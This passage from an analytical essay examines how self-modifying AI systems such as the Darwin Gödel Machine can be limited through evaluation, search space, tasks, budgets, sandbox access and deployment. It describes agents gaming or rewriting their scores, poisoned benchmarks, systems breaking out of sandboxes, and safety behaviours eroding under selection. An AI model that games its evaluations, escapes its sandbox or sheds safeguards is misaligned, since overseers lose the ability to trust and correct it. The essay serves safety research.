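for $n$ modifications. That is about 55% for 80 modifications, the length of the DGM's main run, and more than 99% for 500. The exploit can then spread, because high scorers are more likely to become parents. Under the DGM's rule, a childless agent with a perfect score gets about twice the weight of a childless agent that honestly solves half its tasks.

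One helpful precaution is to instruct the system to make general improvements to the agent instead of fixes for particular tasks, as the DGM's creators did. They wanted to prevent over-specialization, according to public comments quoted in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026). A more basic precaution is to deny the agent access to the scoring program.

Keeping the evaluation fixed conflicts with one aim of the research. In the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including how it evaluates candidates, but they kept that part fixed in their experiments. A system that could rewrite its own test could reach the maximum score without improving. In theory, the Gödel machine avoids this by adopting a new utility function only after proving that the change is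 better under the old one, but systems that rely on benchmark results lack this protection.

### The search space

A limit on the search space can be very firm. For example, a learned optimizer's interface only lets it output changes to a network's weights, so it can't send a message or run a command, however long the search continues.

The limit is much looser when the search edits code. The DGM's agents are written in Python, which can express any computation a computer can carry out. How far the agents move from their starting point is limited mainly by the number of edits and the ability of the models that make them. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code increasingly complex and hard to interpret. People would then find it harder to tell what a new version can do.

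Even a firm limit on outputs says little about how people can use the result:

| Product | What it can output | What people can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | Changes to weights | Training almost any neural network |
| Reinforcement learning rule | Targets for an agent's policy and predictions | Training agents for any reward, in environments that fit its interface |
| Merged language model | Text | Any text task |
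| Coding agent | Code and commands | Any job its tools and permissions allow |

Although the optimizer has the narrowest output in the table, it has one of the widest ranges of use. It can't cause harm by itself, but it could make a harmful model cheaper to train.

### Tasks and data

Developers can also limit what a system learns from. Drexler argues that information missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be missing from its outputs. Inference can fill some gaps, but nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from knowing physics but no language. The limit also extends to other systems, since a component can't pass them information it doesn't have.

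This works well for a rule like Disco103, which receives rewards and predictions but no images or text. It does little for a coding agent, because a benchmark of only Python bugs doesn't remove the chemistry or computer security knowledge in the agent's frozen model.

Searching on narrow tasks doesn't guarantee a narrow product either. The agent that the DGM developed on Python projects also helped with other programming languages, and meta agents developed on paper review and robotics helped with grading maths. Researchers regard such transfer as a success, but it also means that the search tasks are a poor guide to what the product can do.

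The tasks can introduce problems. In the DGM, for example, there was a risk that answers from the hidden tests would reach the agents. Roesner and Kohno showed that deliberately poisoned benchmarks can contaminate some self-modifying coding agents, and that the contamination often persists after further rounds on clean tasks. Anyone who runs such a search therefore needs to know where its tasks came from.

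### Compute and time

A budget limits how many candidates a search can try. The DGM's main run stopped after 80 iterations, and each execution of an agent had a strict time limit. These limits are easy to enforce, even without understanding the agents.

Drexler expects tight budgets to shape behaviour as well. He writes that well-optimized parts of an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That holds if wasted time lowers the score. In the DGM, an agent that solves a task in five minutes scores the same as one that takes ten, as long as both meet the time limit, so the search does not select against whatever an agent does with the extra time.

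A limit on iterations also restricts a hyperagent less than it seems to, because the hyperagent can do more work in each iteration. A cap on total spending or computation would be stricter.

A budget for one search limits only that search. Another team can continue from the stored archive with a new budget. Copying the finished learner takes almost no resources, and Drexler himself stresses that machines can share skills as easily as downloading software. A fixed budget also achieves more as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimated, the same amount of computing will achieve 27 times as much after three years.

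### Access

Researchers can limit what a candidate can access while it runs. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with limited network access and no ability to modify the host computer. They monitored scores and code changes. Their archive recorded which agent each change came from, so they could trace a problem to its source and return to an earlier version.

Drexler adds that people could monitor which other services a system calls on. A system that organizes food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it called on one that makes poisons, the request could set off an alarm, even if nobody understood the system's internal workings.

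An agent's access is hard to restrict without making the agent useless. A coding agent has to run programs, and the DGM's agents also needed a connection to models hosted by other companies. Every permission is a possible route out of the sandbox. In some of the cases Dharna and colleagues describe, systems broke limits that their developers had thought secure.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the DGM's safety partly to sandboxing and partly to the limitations of the best models at the time. The second reason weakens as models improve. Sandboxing may weaken too, because a model that is better at finding faults in software may also be better at finding them in its sandbox. Developers therefore need to retest the sandbox whenever they switch to a stronger model.

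### What people do with the result

The final stage at which a limit can be applied is when people put the finished learner to work. Drexler relies heavily on limits at this stage. He argues that basic research can run quickly with little human intervention, because its products are building blocks that need not affect the world directly. People would exercise control when they turn those building blocks into applications.

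Ngo expects competition to weaken that control. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice or on another system's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep one. The separate systems may then merge into one that both decides and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

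Someone could also use the services to build the kind of agent those services were supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler's report acknowledges this risk, along with the risks that bad actors will misuse the services and that connected services will start to behave like an agent. His main hope is that responsible people will get powerful services first and use them to prepare strong defences. Dai questions whether they would have time, since others could start combining services into an agent as soon as the services existed. Shah suspects that long-term planning is a fundamentally harder problem, which would delay such an agent somewhat. But he concedes that Drexler's arguments aren't strong enough to convince everyone.

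Coding agents give Dai's side some support. The DGM's starting agent was little more than a language model with two tools, so turning a general model into a simple agent takes very little work. This doesn't show that a highly capable long-term planner would be as easy to build. Drexler himself later wrote in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023) that his model anticipates a world where dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

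Publishing these systems makes their use even harder to control. DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, and the DGM's code is public. Zhang and colleagues planned to leave out any component that grants special access to a computer system and to turn sandboxing on by default. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but anyone with the code can turn sandboxing off.

### Does safe behaviour survive self-modification?

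A safety feature can disappear even if nobody attacks the system and no agent games the score. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before deleting files, and the benchmark never tests this. If each modification has a 2% chance of removing the feature by accident, the chance that it survives 30 generations is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. If asking for confirmation also lowers the agent's score by slowing it down, selection will favour versions without it, and the feature will probably disappear sooner.

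Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if the benchmark doesn't cover safety and robustness. Freezing the model gives some protection, since the search can't undo safety training stored in the model's weights. But the search can still change the instructions, tools and checks around the model, which also affect what the agent does.

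Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the DGM's agents. They monitored scores and code changes, which is a reasonable way to catch obvious harm but could easily miss a gradual loss of caution. To detect that, researchers would have to give the same safety tests to the starting agent and its descendants, all running on the same underlying model, and repeat the whole search several times.

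Roesner and Kohno cite two papers on the safety of self-evolving agents or their "misevolution", meaning changes for the worse as they modify themselves. They describe both as broad surveys of possible threats with limited empirical case studies. Self-modification could plausibly erode safe behaviour, but these sources don't establish how quickly this happens in practice, or whether it usually does.

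### Putting safety into the score

Zhang and colleagues propose using the same process to make agents safer. If the outer score included safety or transparency, the search might find better safeguards, just as it found better editing tools. The hallucination experiment was a first attempt at this, and it also showed the main difficulty, which is that agents can game a safety score too.

Which agent the search selects also depends on how the score combines safety with performance. Suppose one agent scores 50 on coding and 90 on safety, while another scores 70 and 75. The second has the higher simple average, 72.5 to 70, although it is less safe. If the search instead rejects every agent below 85 on safety, it selects the first.

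A minimum score is less reliable when the search tests many candidates, because one that falls short of the standard can pass by luck. An agent that behaves safely 80% of the time has about a 13% chance of scoring at least 85 on a random set of 100 tests. Among 20 such agents, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. Testing the winner again on new cases would catch most of these false passes, provided the search never uses those cases to choose between candidates.

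Zhang and colleagues also suggest building written principles into the agent from the start. Getting the system to keep to those principles would be difficult, so they suggest it might include a part that the agent can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it. This would restore some of the separation between developer and product that Drexler recommends. The protected part would still need a reliable test for when to stop the agent, and it would work only in copies of the agent that people run with it in place.
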